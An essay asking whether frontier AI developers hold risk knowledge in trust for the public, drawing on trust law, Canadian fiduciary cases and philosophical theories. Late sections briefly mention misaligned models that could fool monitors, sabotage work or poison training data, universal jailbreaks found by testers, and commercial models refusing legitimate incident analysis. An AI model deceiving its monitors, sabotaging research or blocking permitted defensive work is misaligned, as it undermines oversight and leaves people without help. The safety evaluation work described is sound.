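# Do AI developers hold knowledge of AI risk in trust for the public?

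## What is a fiduciary, and how could the idea apply to AI developers?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They build up *risk knowledge*, meaning knowledge of their own models' dangers, by testing for dangerous abilities, investigating incidents, recording where safeguards fail and making internal forecasts. Outsiders often have no practical way of getting this knowledge. Suppose a developer's security staff find in an internal test that an unreleased model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. Only the developer has the model, the test and the logs. Its managers can publish the result, report it to a government, postpone the release or strengthen the safeguards. They can also file the result away and release the model on schedule. The people the break-ins would harm do not know there is a result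 to ask about.

Almost everyone would agree that the managers must not lie about the test. It is less clear whether they may keep quiet about it, or treat the public's safety as one business consideration among several. Fiduciary theory, a part of law and moral philosophy, may help answer this. A *fiduciary* is someone who has power over a dependent party's interests and must use it for that party's benefit. Standard examples are trustees, lawyers, doctors and company directors. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) dates the idea back to Hammurabi's Code.

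### Loyalty, care and candour

A trust is the simplest example. In CALI's *Duty to Account and Inform*, a chapter of an open casebook for law students, A leaves a house to B in trust for C. B, the *trustee*, controls the house but must manage it for the benefit of C, the *beneficiary*, and answer to C for how he does so. The house loses value, and B decides to cut the insurance on it and tells C. If C doesn't object and a court approves B's account, B may escape liability for a later loss that the insurance would have covered. But he is still liable if he misrepresented vital facts, because C's consent must be informed.

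The *duty of loyalty* forbids a fiduciary to put his own interests, or a third party's, before the beneficiary's. The law firm Kingsley Napley quotes the usual English statement of the duty, from Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew (1998), which entitles the client to "single-minded loyalty". For example, a lawyer who represents a tenant in an eviction case cannot also act for the landlord, even if she thinks she could treat them both fairly. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023), a working paper on American law, divides loyalty into several rules, including rules against conflicts with the fiduciary's own interests, conflicts with duties to other people, and keeping the profits of a conflicted deal. The lawyer breaks the second of these rules as soon as she takes the landlord's case, whether or not the tenant loses anything by it.

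That last point separates loyalty from most everyday duties. Boine illustrates it with an example from the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards. The retailer Target worked out which of its customers were pregnant. The customers disliked getting coupons that gave this away, so Target hid the baby coupons among deliberately irrelevant ones for wine glasses and lawnmower blades. This was legal, and any injury is hard to identify. But a company that owed those customers loyalty could not have used its knowledge of them in that way.

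The *duty of care* requires a fiduciary to act competently and with adequate information. Company directors owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* defines the standard as the care that a reasonably prudent person in a similar position would think appropriate. A director who votes to buy another company without looking at its accounts fails in this duty, even if she has nothing to gain from the purchase and honestly believes in it.

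The *duty of candour* is the duty to tell the beneficiary material facts, whether or not the beneficiary asks. A material fact is one that would matter to a reasonable person's decision. Doctors owe this duty when they seek informed consent. For example, a surgeon who knows that an operation sometimes damages the voice must tell the patient beforehand, even if the patient does not ask. Some trust statutes include a version of this duty. Under the Maine Legislature's *Duty to inform and report*, a trustee must keep certain beneficiaries reasonably informed about how the trust is run and about the material facts "necessary for them to protect their interests". The general duty in the Massachusetts General Court's *Duty to inform and report* covers only how the trust is run.

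Of the three duties, candour has the least settled place in the law. Boine treats disclosure as part of loyalty or care, depending on the context. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, counts candour as a separate duty alongside loyalty, care and good faith. The legal scholar Dibadj finds company directors' duty of candour "painfully unclear", both in how much they must disclose and in when the duty begins. Anyone applying candour to AI developers would probably have to define part of the duty from scratch.

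### A seller may stay silent where a trustee may not

All this is more than strangers owe one another in a sale, as *Neil W. Swinton vs. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (1942) shows. In September 1938 the Massachusetts bank sold Swinton a house for his family to live in. Swinton said that termites had infested the house, that the bank knew it, and that he could not readily have seen the damage. He found out nearly two years later and had to pay for repairs and termite control. The state's highest court assumed that all of this was true and still ruled that he had no claim.

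Justice Qua, who wrote the opinion, noted that the bank had told no lie or half-truth and had done nothing to stop Swinton from inspecting the house. The two sides had dealt "at arm's length", each looking after its own interests. If the bank were liable, every seller who keeps quiet about a hidden defect would be too, and apparently so would every buyer who notices a hidden merit and doesn't tell the seller. Qua thought this too high a standard to impose on ordinary people. The same court repeated the rule in *Kannavos v. Annino*, a later case about the sale of property.

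Qua had remarked that nothing in the case showed "any fiduciary relation between the parties". There would be one if the seller were Swinton's trustee, selling him a house the trustee owned. The section of the Louisiana Revised Statutes headed *Dealing on own account* (2023) requires a trustee who deals with a beneficiary for himself to deal fairly and communicate all the material facts that he "knows or should know". Termites are surely material, so silence, for which the bank was not liable, would put the trustee in breach. Because the duty covers what he "should know", a trustee who deliberately avoided looking under the floorboards could not rely on his ignorance.

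The burden of proof can move too. The Maine Legislature's *Duty of loyalty* begins from the rule that a trustee runs the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". If he makes a deal with a beneficiary outside the trust and gains an unusual advantage from it, the beneficiary can undo the deal unless the trustee shows that it was fair. And where a trustee sells his own property to the trust itself, CALI's *Duty of Loyalty* describes a remedy that Swinton would have liked: the beneficiary can sue to make the trustee take the property back and return the price. The trustee's defence is that the person who set up the trust authorised the sale, or that the beneficiaries agreed to it after full disclosure, and even then the deal has to be fair. (These rules come from two states and a textbook, so they give the general pattern of trust law. They do not tell us what a Massachusetts court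 would have done in 1942.)

The developer with the alarming test result would have to disclose it without being asked if it owed the public what a trustee owes a beneficiary. If it owed the public only what the bank owed Swinton, it could stay silent, as long as it published no false safety claims or half-truths.

### Law as it is, law as it might be, and morality

The claim that AI developers are fiduciaries of the public can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

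It can be a claim that a court applying existing law would hold a developer to fiduciary duties towards the public. This looks weak. Benthall and Shekman describe the application of fiduciary duties to computer systems as unsettled law, and they are writing mainly about companies and the people they serve, a much closer relationship than that between a company and the general public. Courts can be cautious about finding fiduciary duties even when the parties meet face to face. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) concerned car dealers who arranged loans for their customers while lenders paid the dealers commissions that the customers knew little or nothing about. As the law firm Cooley explains in *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commissions*, part of the central issue was whether these payments were secret profits in breach of fiduciary duty. The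 court held that the dealers were at arm's length from their customers, and that a customer's trust did not by itself make a dealer a fiduciary. An AI developer's directors are already fiduciaries, but under ordinary company law they owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Those duties could well conflict with candour towards the public when a test result is bad for business.

Calling AI developers fiduciaries can also be a claim about what the law should be. Boine proposes fiduciary duties for companies that deploy AI systems, owed both to people who knowingly use a system and to people on whom a company uses one without their knowledge. Benthall and Shekman list several bills that would bring fiduciary ideas into American data law, including the Data Care Act of 2021 and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. They also read the European Union's Data Governance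 Act as making fiduciaries of certain companies that manage people's data for them. These measures deal with what companies do with personal data, so a law that made developers trustees of their test results for the public would go well beyond them.

Finally, it can be a moral claim that developers owe the public a *quasi-fiduciary duty*, a moral duty with the content of a fiduciary duty, although no court has recognised a fiduciary relationship. This claim has the best prospects, and the law is still relevant to it because judges have spent centuries working out what people with power over others owe them. But courts can decline to enforce a moral duty for practical reasons. Qua admitted that Swinton's complaint had "a certain appeal to the moral sense", probably, he thought, because termites were uncommon in Massachusetts and buyers were off their guard against a danger they could not see.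 He objected that a court "cannot provide special rules for termites" and could hardly sort hidden defects by how likely a buyer was to find them. Because his objection concerns what courts can manage, the bank may still have behaved badly, and a developer might likewise do wrong by a silence that no court would punish.

In all three versions, companies and the people who run them would owe the duties. Benthall and Shekman and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) instead discuss how to design a fiduciary AI system, meaning software that serves its user as a fiduciary would. A developer could build such a system and still hide all its test results from the public.

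### The argument

The moral claim needs an argument, and its simplest form runs as follows.

1. Frontier developers alone hold certain risk knowledge.
2. The public's safety depends on that knowledge.
3. Developers decide alone what becomes of it.
4. Whoever is in such a position towards others owes them fiduciary duties.
5. So frontier developers owe the public loyalty, care and candour in what they do with that knowledge.

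Premises 1, 2 and 3 are factual claims that can hold to different degrees, and they can be true of one piece of knowledge but false of another. If outside researchers can find a danger by experimenting with the released model, premise 1 fails for that danger. If a statute requires developers to give a regulator certain kinds of results, premise 3 fails at least partly for those results, and there is less need for a moral theory to get them disclosed. The argument is strongest for cases like the opening example, an internal test of a model that nobody else has.

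Premise 4 is a moral claim, so no discovery about AI companies could establish it. Something a little like premises 1 to 3 was true of the savings bank, which knew about the termites and chose to say nothing while Swinton's house was at stake. The court still found no fiduciary duty. A defender of premise 4 can reply that Swinton was much less dependent than the public is. He could have asked about pests, hired an inspector or bought another house, while someone who has never used an AI model has no comparable way to avoid the consequences of one. Qua himself mentioned the lack of any "dependence upon the defendant". The reply has some force, but it assumes that dependence and one-sided power can create a fiduciary duty, and theorists disagree about whether they can. Lange thinks the powerful party must not only have discretionary control but also have undertaken to act for the other, which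 is why promises such as those in OpenAI's Charter matter to the debate.

If a developer holds its knowledge of AI risk in trust for the public, the duty of loyalty would forbid it to conceal the network test to protect a launch date. Care would require it to run such tests competently and to find out what it should know. Candour would require it to tell people what they need to know to protect themselves, without waiting to be asked, although the public is presumably better off if the working method for breaking into networks is not published.

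The public is also an unusual beneficiary. Lange, who argues that developers are fiduciaries of their *users*, focuses on each user's relationship with the developer because, he says, fiduciary duties have specific beneficiaries. The users he describes return to an assistant over weeks or months, tell it about themselves and come to rely on the company behind it. Most people whom a dangerous model could harm have no such relationship with its developer, and some have never heard of the company.

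## Are vulnerability, dependence and discretionary power enough to create a fiduciary duty?

Under premise 4, anyone who alone controls knowledge on which other people's safety depends owes those people fiduciary duties. The Supreme Court of Canada worked for more than twenty years on the more general question of whether a person becomes a fiduciary just by having power over someone who cannot protect himself. Some judges elsewhere thought the court was far too ready to say yes. In 1988 the Chief Justice of Australia joked that all Canadians either owed fiduciary duties, were owed them, or were judges creating new ones, as the legal scholar Paul Miller (2011) recalls in *A Theory of Fiduciary Liability*.

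### The Canadian cases

Some relationships are fiduciary by category, such as those between trustee and beneficiary or lawyer and client. The relationship between AI developers and the public is not usually listed among them, so anyone who claims it is fiduciary has to point to facts about it. Justice Bertha Wilson gave the best-known Canadian list of relevant facts in her dissent in Frame v Smith (1987), where a father sued his former wife and her new husband for keeping him from his children. She wrote that in relationships courts already recognised as fiduciary, the fiduciary has some discretion or power, can use it unilaterally to affect the other person's legal or practical interests, and has that person peculiarly at his mercy. She called people vulnerable in this sense when even their best efforts could not prevent a harmful use of the power.

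The developer with the alarming network test fits this description well. Its managers decide alone what to do with the result. Their decision affects the practical interests of others, such as a hospital whose records the model could reach. The hospital can patch its software and keep backups, but it cannot cite a test it has never heard of to object to the model's release.

But the description also fits many people who are not fiduciaries. The owner of a town's only factory could ruin most of the residents by closing it, but he is still free to consider his own profits when he decides. Wilson offered her list only as a "rough and ready guide". Two years later, in Lac Minerals v International Corona, Justice Sopinka said that a relationship could have every characteristic on the list and still not be fiduciary. Corona, a small mining company, had told the larger Lac about promising land while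 the two were negotiating a joint venture, and Lac bought the land for itself. The court held Lac liable for breach of confidence, but a majority refused to call it a fiduciary. So even a legal duty about how knowledge is used need not be a fiduciary one.

In Hodgkinson v Simms (1994), by contrast, the majority held that an adviser was his client's fiduciary. Hodgkinson worked in investment but knew little about tax, so he took advice from Simms, who recommended a series of real estate projects without mentioning that the companies behind them were paying him referral fees. The market crashed and Hodgkinson lost his investment. Justice La Forest, writing for the majority, said that vulnerability was "not the hallmark" of a fiduciary relationship, only an important sign of one. People are vulnerable in many relationships that the law handles by other means, such as the rules on negligent advice.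 La Forest also considered trust, reliance, confidentiality, the complexity and importance of the subject, and what the parties could reasonably expect of each other. The dissenters wanted a stricter test, under which the client must have ceded effective power to the adviser.

La Forest's approach gives mixed support for treating a developer as a fiduciary. AI risk is complex and important. But Hodgkinson asked Simms for advice and acted on it, whereas most of the people a dangerous model could harm have never asked its developer anything.

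The court became much stricter in Galambos v Perez (2009). Estela Perez joined Michael Galambos's law firm as its bookkeeper and in effect became its office manager. According to practicePRO (2010), which advises Ontario lawyers on avoiding claims, she noticed early in 2002 that the firm could not cover its payroll, so she took out a personal loan and paid $40,000 into the firm's account. The law blog post *Supreme Court clarifies ad hoc fiduciary relationships* (2009) adds that Galambos had not asked for the money, found out several days later and told her to reimburse herself with interest. She kept lending, mostly without his prior knowledge, until she had lent about $200,000. The firm went bankrupt before repaying her, and she sued Galambos personally.

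Perez complained that Galambos should have supervised her handling of the firm's finances more closely and kept her from putting her own money at risk, not that he had been disloyal. An appeal court in British Columbia agreed that he was her fiduciary, because he had more power and she was vulnerable and dependent on him. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. Justice Cromwell found that Galambos had no discretionary power over Perez's interests in the loans, which she herself had decided to make. He also held that nobody becomes a fiduciary in this way without an undertaking to act in the other person's interests, and that the other person's expectations, however reasonable, cannot create the duty on their own. He wrote that describing the role of fiduciary law as protecting the vulnerable "puts the matter too broadly".

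An undertaking can be implied. Courts may look at professional norms, common industry practice, and whether the alleged fiduciary induced the other person to rely on the fiduciary's loyalty. Cromwell contrasted Perez with a nanny whose employers, in an earlier case, had taken over her immigration and employment affairs and could make decisions about them without her knowledge.

Bennett Jones' *Fiduciary Law and the Constructive Trust* (2012), a law firm's commentary, concludes that Galambos and the later Elder Advocates decision narrowed the test for a fiduciary relationship. Under the narrower test, an AI developer would owe the public no fiduciary duty unless it had undertaken to act in the public's interests, however many people its silence endangered. Companies' public promises might count as that undertaking. But Dickson, who had argued for a narrow rule as one of Galambos's lawyers,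 reads the judgment in his *Case Summary Galambos v Perez, 2009 SCC 48* as also requiring the beneficiary to transfer the discretionary power to the fiduciary. On his reading, even an explicit promise to humanity might not be enough, because the public never had the developer's test results and so could not have handed them over.

### Miller on power as authority

Miller distinguishes three kinds of power to explain why it matters whether the powerful party was given its power or simply has it. A cleaner with a key to your house has access to your belongings, and a critic whose reviews can close your restaurant has influence over your livelihood. Miller argues that only the third kind, authority, makes someone a fiduciary. Authority is a legal capacity to act on matters that are properly another person's own, such as a guardian's capacity to sell a child's land.

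Authority makes otherwise wrongful conduct rightful. A patient's consent, for example, allows a surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise be an assault. Miller describes fiduciary power as a means that rightfully belongs to the beneficiary, although someone else is using it. He uses this idea to explain loyalty. A guardian who sells a child's land is exercising the child's legal capacity, so he may exercise it only for the child.

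Miller excludes mere influence for several reasons. People can gain influence over others by accident, whereas fiduciary relationships normally begin on purpose. Authority can come with terms that give its holder more or less discretion, but influence has no terms, and a person either has it or does not. Several people may also influence the same person without anything making one of them specially responsible for her. Miller similarly limits the relevant vulnerability to the beneficiary's exposure to misuse of the fiduciary's authority, so a person's poverty, ignorance or bad luck is not enough.

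A frontier developer has great influence over the public but no authority over it in this sense. It cannot sign contracts or consent to risks on the public's behalf. If it releases the network-breaking model and someone uses the model against the hospital, the hospital will complain that the company had no right to expose it to that danger. A child whose guardian sells the child's land to a friend at half price has a different complaint, since the guardian had the right to sell the land but used that right to benefit someone other than the child.

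On Miller's theory, a company that acquires power over people without their agreement escapes a fiduciary duty that it would owe if they had agreed. This may seem perverse, but the company can still owe them duties that do not depend on authority, such as the duty not to injure people by carelessness. Miller also allows that fiduciary relationships can exceptionally arise without any undertaking. For example, a parent who never meant to have a child is still the child's fiduciary. This exception gives developers' critics only limited help, because the parent still has authority over the child.

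Miller's view rests on the moral idea that people are equally free, so I cannot make you serve my ends just by trusting you to. This is a good reason not to treat a chance bystander as someone's trustee. It is a weaker reason not to treat a company as one when the company chose to build the dangerous model. But creating a danger usually leads to a duty to prevent the harm or warn people about it, and a company can do both without being anyone's trustee.

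### Smith on critical resources

D. Gordon Smith (2002), in *The Critical Resource Theory of Fiduciary Duty*, argues instead that a fiduciary acts on behalf of a beneficiary while exercising discretion over a "critical resource" that belongs to the beneficiary. A tenant has discretion over the landlord's house but lives in it for his own benefit, so he is not a fiduciary. An electrician is not a fiduciary either, because he works for the homeowner's benefit and has access to the house but does not have discretion over it in Smith's sense.

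Smith prefers "critical resource" to "property" to include things like the confidences a client shares with a lawyer. One of his examples is a secret cheesecake recipe. A baker who uses the recipe as its owner's employee owes the owner loyalty, and may not keep the profits if he starts a rival business with it. An entrepreneur who buys an exclusive licence to the same recipe may use it entirely for her own gain. She controls the recipe at least as much as the employee does, but she isn't baking on the owner's behalf.

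Risk knowledge could be a critical resource, since confidential information can be one, and the developer clearly has discretion over it. But the developer produced the network test with its own staff on its own model, mainly for its own business. Under Smith's requirements, the developer looks more like the owner of the recipe than like either baker. Some risk knowledge comes from outsiders, for instance when a user's private conversation reveals that a safeguard has failed. Smith's theory might then support a duty to that user about what she had confided, but this falls well short of a duty to everyone.

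Smith does not define "critical resources" precisely, so a critic could argue that the public's safety is one. That reading would be far too broad, because every driver would then be managing the critical resources of every pedestrian. Smith also thinks courts should refuse to find a fiduciary duty where the supposed beneficiary has only a "vague expectation" of loyalty, which is roughly the position of someone who hopes that AI companies will look after her. But he describes which relationships courts treat as fiduciary without judging whether they are right to do so, so his theory counts against the legal claim about developers more than against the moral one.

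### Undertakings and bargains

The legal scholar James Edelman, in *When Do Fiduciary Duties Arise?* (2010), takes the idea of an undertaking further than Cromwell did. He argues that fiduciary duties, even those in the traditional categories, come from what people have undertaken to do. As with a contract, the test is what a reasonable person would understand from someone's words and conduct, so a company could not escape the duty by showing that it privately meant nothing by its promise. A company that had neither made a promise nor implied one by its conduct would owe no fiduciary duty. If Edelman is right, the answer may differ between frontier developers. Two developers could have the same dangerous model and the same secret test result, but one might owe the public a duty that the other does not, because only the first had told the public that it would put safety before profit.

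Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who analyse law in economic terms, go further. They wrote in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993) that "[f]iduciary duties are not special duties; they have no moral footing". They think these duties are default terms that apply when the parties to a bargain have not settled a point themselves. Klass (2016), in *What If Fiduciary Obligations Are Like Contractual Ones?*, explains the method with the example of a tenant who is about to rely on an obscure clause in a twenty-year-old lease. To decide whether he must remind the landlord of the clause, a court should ask what the two would have agreed if they had had the time and resources to settle the question. For a fiduciary, the court should ask what rational and fully informed parties would have agreed. If the real parties agreed otherwise, their agreement prevails.

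On a strict reading, this theory excludes the public, since most people have no bargain with a developer and so there are no gaps for a fiduciary duty to fill. If they did bargain, they would presumably want to hear about a model that can break into hospital computer systems, but they would also have to consider the drawbacks of requiring disclosure. Easterbrook and Fischel stress that changing one term of a deal affects the others, and a very strict duty to disclose bad results might lead developers to run fewer tests.

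The imaginary bargain is a useful exercise, but Klass points out that its parties have not consented to anything. Their agreement is a device for working out which rule would make people better off, and any force it has comes from those benefits. So if the bargain favoured a disclosure rule, that would give a legislature a reason to adopt one, but it would not show that a developer already owes the public loyalty. Klass also doubts that welfare captures all the law's reasons for recognising fiduciary duties, which leaves room for a moral basis that Easterbrook and Fischel deny.

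### Goodin on vulnerability

Premise 4 is a moral claim, so it can be true even if a legal theory fails. The philosopher Robert Goodin gives it more support than the lawyers do. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argues that we owe more to our families, friends and clients than to strangers because their interests are especially vulnerable to what we do. The more our choices affect them, the greater our responsibility. Many people think these responsibilities come from choosing the ties or making promises, but Goodin finds choice a poor explanation, partly because we owe a good deal to relatives we never chose. His account implies that we can be responsible for strangers too, even without any undertaking.

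A hiker who alone knows that a footbridge has rotted through plainly ought to warn the walkers heading towards it, even though she has promised them nothing and has no authority over them. An AI developer has a stronger duty to warn than she does, because it built the system that poses the risk. Goodin's argument therefore seems to succeed where the legal theories run into difficulty, at least for knowledge that nobody else has.

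The hiker does not seem to owe the walkers loyalty, though. Suppose she runs a ferry nearby and puts up a large, accurate warning sign mainly because she wants customers. The walkers are safe, and she has done everything needed to protect them. A trustee could not defend herself this way, because acting under a conflict of interest is disloyal even if the beneficiary loses nothing.

A developer can also protect the public without being candid. If the developer quietly fixes the safeguards so that nobody can use the model to break into networks, it may have protected the public completely, but a fiduciary might still have to tell the public about the test. Goodin's argument yields a duty to keep people from harm, which requires disclosure only where disclosure helps prevent harm.

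One could try to derive a duty of loyalty from a duty to protect. A company with a launch date to meet may well misjudge how dangerous its model is, so perhaps it can protect people reliably only by keeping its commercial interests out of the decision. This is probably the most promising route from vulnerability to something like a fiduciary duty. But it supports loyalty only as a means to safety, so the argument would fail if independent testers could make the public just as safe while the company pursued its profits.

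### Lange on developers and their users

Lange does argue for a duty of loyalty, but one owed to the users of AI assistants. He begins with three features of the relationship between user and developer. The developer has continuing discretionary control over things that matter to the user's welfare, including her mental health, attention and capacity to make decisions. She is vulnerable to the developer's choices because she cannot inspect its training data or evaluations, and leaving the service does not fully protect her. And she relies more on the developer's judgment the longer she uses the assistant.

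Lange also requires an undertaking, since employers have discretionary control over their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries. He thinks a developer gives one through the product's design. An assistant built for advice or companionship seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user's interests, which encourages the user to rely on it. He says that such undertakings are typically binding in fiduciary law even where a contract disclaims them.

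This fits Cromwell's remark that a court may ask whether someone induced another to rely on his loyalty. It is less clear that a friendly manner amounts to a commitment. Hotel receptionists are attentive too, but guests do not think of the hotel as their trustee. Lange would answer that the strength of the undertaking depends on what the system is for, how much personal disclosure it invites and how long the company intends people to use it. A tool for a single session may not meet the threshold. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, with her own instructions and stored personal context, meets all three conditions in his view. Once a product meets the threshold, all the duties apply, although they demand more of a companion than of a productivity tool.

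He derives four duties, including loyalty and care. Under the duty of loyalty, the developer must not let its interest in keeping people engaged shape the assistant's behaviour at their expense. It must remove this conflict of interest if it can, or otherwise stop it from affecting its judgment. If it can do neither, it must cease the activity. The duty of care includes a duty to look for harm to users. A user who slides into delusion over several months may not notice, but the developer could detect the pattern in its aggregate data, and it is at fault if it doesn't look.

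Candour requires the developer to be honest about what it can sustain, and to give notice of important changes and explain them. Lange cites research on an AI companion whose developer changed its behaviour without telling users. The share of posts about mental health in its user community then rose roughly fivefold. Good faith covers a case the other duties miss. Suppose a company makes its assistant resist users' requests more often because it sincerely believes this is good for them. The company expects the change to reduce engagement and announces it in advance. The company has not been selfish or secretive, but users never authorised it to remake the assistant around its own idea of what is good for them.

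If Lange is right, the fiduciary idea applies to frontier developers in at least one of their relationships, but his argument does not automatically cover the public. A patient at the threatened hospital who has never used an AI model is at least as vulnerable as any user. But no assistant has presented itself to him as being on his side, so there is no undertaking, which Lange's theory requires to turn the other features into a fiduciary relationship.

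Lange deliberately confines his account to extended use of commercial assistants that a developer hosts, and to the individual relationship between developer and user. He borrows a picture of AI alignment with four parties (the AI system, the user, the developer and society) but takes no position on fiduciary duties outside the developer-user relationship. His account is also narrower than proposals to treat digital platforms in general as "information fiduciaries".

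Even a devoted user would get limited help from his duty of candour. It covers the facts she needs to protect her interests within the relationship, such as a coming change to the assistant's memory. The network test concerns a danger she shares with her neighbours, and it is hard to see why months of conversation should give her a better claim to hear about it than they have.

For a developer that is sitting on such a result, and a public that has no dealings with it, the theories give these answers:

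| Theory | What makes someone a fiduciary, or otherwise responsible | Does the developer meet the condition towards the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson in Frame v Smith | Discretion, unilateral effect on another's interests, and that person's vulnerability | Satisfied, but these are signs and do not prove a fiduciary relationship |
| La Forest in Hodgkinson v Simms | The whole relationship, including trust, reliance and reasonable expectations | Disputed: the subject is complex and important, but most people have sought no advice |
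| Cromwell in Galambos v Perez | Discretionary power and an undertaking to act for the other person | Disputed: it depends on whether public promises count as an undertaking |
| Miller | Discretionary authority over another's practical interests | Not satisfied: the developer has influence without authority |
| Smith | Acting on another's behalf with discretion over that person's critical resource | Not satisfied: the developer made the knowledge for its own purposes |
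| Edelman | An undertaking, as a reasonable person would understand it | Disputed: the answer may differ between companies |
| Easterbrook and Fischel | A bargain with gaps that default terms can fill | Not satisfied: most of the public has no bargain with the developer |
| Goodin | Another person's vulnerability to one's choices | Satisfied, but the result is a duty to protect, without loyalty for its own sake |
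| Lange | Control, vulnerability and reliance, together with an undertaking made through design | Not satisfied for the public; disputed for regular users |

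## How much does the public depend on developers to learn about AI risk?

Most theorists who deny that vulnerability alone creates a fiduciary duty still count it as part of the case for one. The hospital that has never heard of the network test looks completely vulnerable. But people outside the companies have discovered a good deal about AI risk. Anyone who has gotten a chatbot to give advice it is meant to refuse, for example, has found a safeguard failure without the developer's help. So the public may depend heavily on developers for some kinds of risk knowledge and hardly at all for others.

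### Who can find out what

Developers are the first to learn about some risks, and the public may never hear of them. Only the developer can test a model it has not released or read the records of a training run. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and the developer may keep the raw text private. Outsiders also have no way to notice a near miss, such as a dangerous action that a monitoring system stops.

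Developers also use their most capable models internally, to write code, generate training data and test other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes questions that developers should answer about this internal use, which give a fair idea of what outsiders usually don't know. They include how long the models work without a person steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have checked if a model can fool the systems that monitor it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could manipulate safety research or poison the training data of later models. An outsider who tested one of those later models might notice strange behavior but would struggle to trace its cause.

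Outside evaluators can learn more if the company gives them access to an unreleased model, a version with weaker safeguards or some of its internal documents. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), wider access can leak trade secrets or weaken security, and helping evaluators takes staff time. The paper suggests borrowing precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically. But companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires, and when access is voluntary, the company decides who gets it and what they see.

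Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can experiment with it. If the model is *open-weight*, people can also download the files that make it work, run it on their own computers and modify it without asking permission. Even then, they do not have everything the developer may have. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that AI companies have over people who want evidence from them, and access to the model is only one. Another is the logs of how people use a system, which the paper treats as the main source of information about its behaviour in practice. (With an open-weight model the developer may be in the dark too, because it gets no logs from people who run the model on their own machines.)

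Examining the evidence also takes expertise and computing power, so in practice only a fairly small group can do it. A retired teacher who worries about AI will have to rely on experts regardless, but she is much better off if she can choose among independent experts who check one another than if every expert who has seen the evidence works for the developer.

### What developers publish

The best-known attempt to measure AI developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which people build other products.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover the data and computing power used to build each company's flagship model, the model's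 properties and release, and its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta belonged to a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

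The fall since 2024 partly reflects changes in method. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is hiding a lot of danger, because companies also lose points for not disclosing things like their water use or organisation chart. Most companies disclose more on the ten indicators that cover a model's risks and the measures against them. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' risks, but often with too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders assess a model before its release. Someone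 who reads that a model passed a safety test therefore often has to take the developer's word for it. Philosophers call this *epistemic dependence*, which means having to rely on someone else for knowledge one cannot check oneself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that two of the companies, xAI and Midjourney, shared no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

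A more basic problem with using the index as evidence of dependence is that it scores each company on a released model, such as OpenAI's o3. It therefore doesn't measure how much a company withholds about models that nobody outside the company has seen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, concludes that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, and about how well different precautions work. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, the policies that set out what a company will do if a model proves dangerous. Most of the frameworks are recent, there is little public information, and there are no standard external audits. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that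 it had crossed a danger threshold, and they tightened their safeguards as a precaution. Outsiders could debate whether this was enough, but their starting point was the companies' own account of the tests.

The same review lists questions that nobody, including developers, can answer yet. One is how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks. The public may still depend on developers for data that would help answer these questions, such as records of how people use the models.

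### What outsiders have found for themselves

The evidence that the public doesn't depend on developers is strongest for released models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have repeatedly bypassed state-of-the-art safeguards, sometimes just by rewording a request. They could publish such results even if every developer insisted that its safeguards were sound.

Ordinary customers also discover problems with AI models. When staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were investigating a break-in in July 2026, they asked leading commercial models to analyse the attacker's activity. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker planning one. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model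 that they ran on their own equipment. They told the developers that safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks could also hinder defence against them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI cited the institute's evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex, multi-step cyber operations. The institute had compared leading commercial models with open-weight ones on simulated networks. Anyone following this work would have known that AI models were getting better at breaking into computer systems, but not what a particular unreleased model had done in a test the week before.

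Outsiders with special access have gone further. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The government testers found weaknesses, including "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a safeguard across many different requests, and the companies used the results to strengthen their systems. David Rein of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the internal systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. For a separate review of the risk that Anthropic's models could sabotage the company's work, METR staff received existing internal documents and questioned the company in writing and in conversation.

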